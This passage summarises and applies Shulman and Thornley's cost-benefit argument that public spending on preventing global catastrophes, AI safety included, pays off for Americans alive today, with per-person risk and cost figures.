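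Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 per cent of the years of life that Americans would gain from preventing a global catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025. They argue that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations don't matter. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade at about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

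Their cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains, but dividing the totals by the population shows what the package does for one person. It costs each American about $1,200 and, on their cautious assumptions, lowers each person's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800, a reduction worth about $1,960 today. The package therefore passes the same ex ante test as the road programme, at least for a person with average risk and average willingness to pay for safety.

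Some kinds of catastrophe prevention would fail this test. Shulman and Thornley discuss refuges that could help civilisation recover after a disaster. These might matter enormously to future generations, but they would do little for most people now alive, because there wouldn't be room for them. A critic can therefore reject public spending on refuges and still support measures that make a disaster less likely. This objection to refuges doesn't apply to AI safety, which, like vaccination, can protect people who already exist.

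We can also apply the ex ante test to AI alone. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, or about $30 for each American. On their cautious assumptions, the money is well spent if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 1 in 117,000. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing each of us in that time, the spending would have to remove only about 1/12,000 of that risk. If the chance is 0.005 per cent, it would have to remove about a sixth. If the chance is one in a million, as in Curran's example, eliminating the risk would be worth less than $4 to each person, far below the $30 cost.
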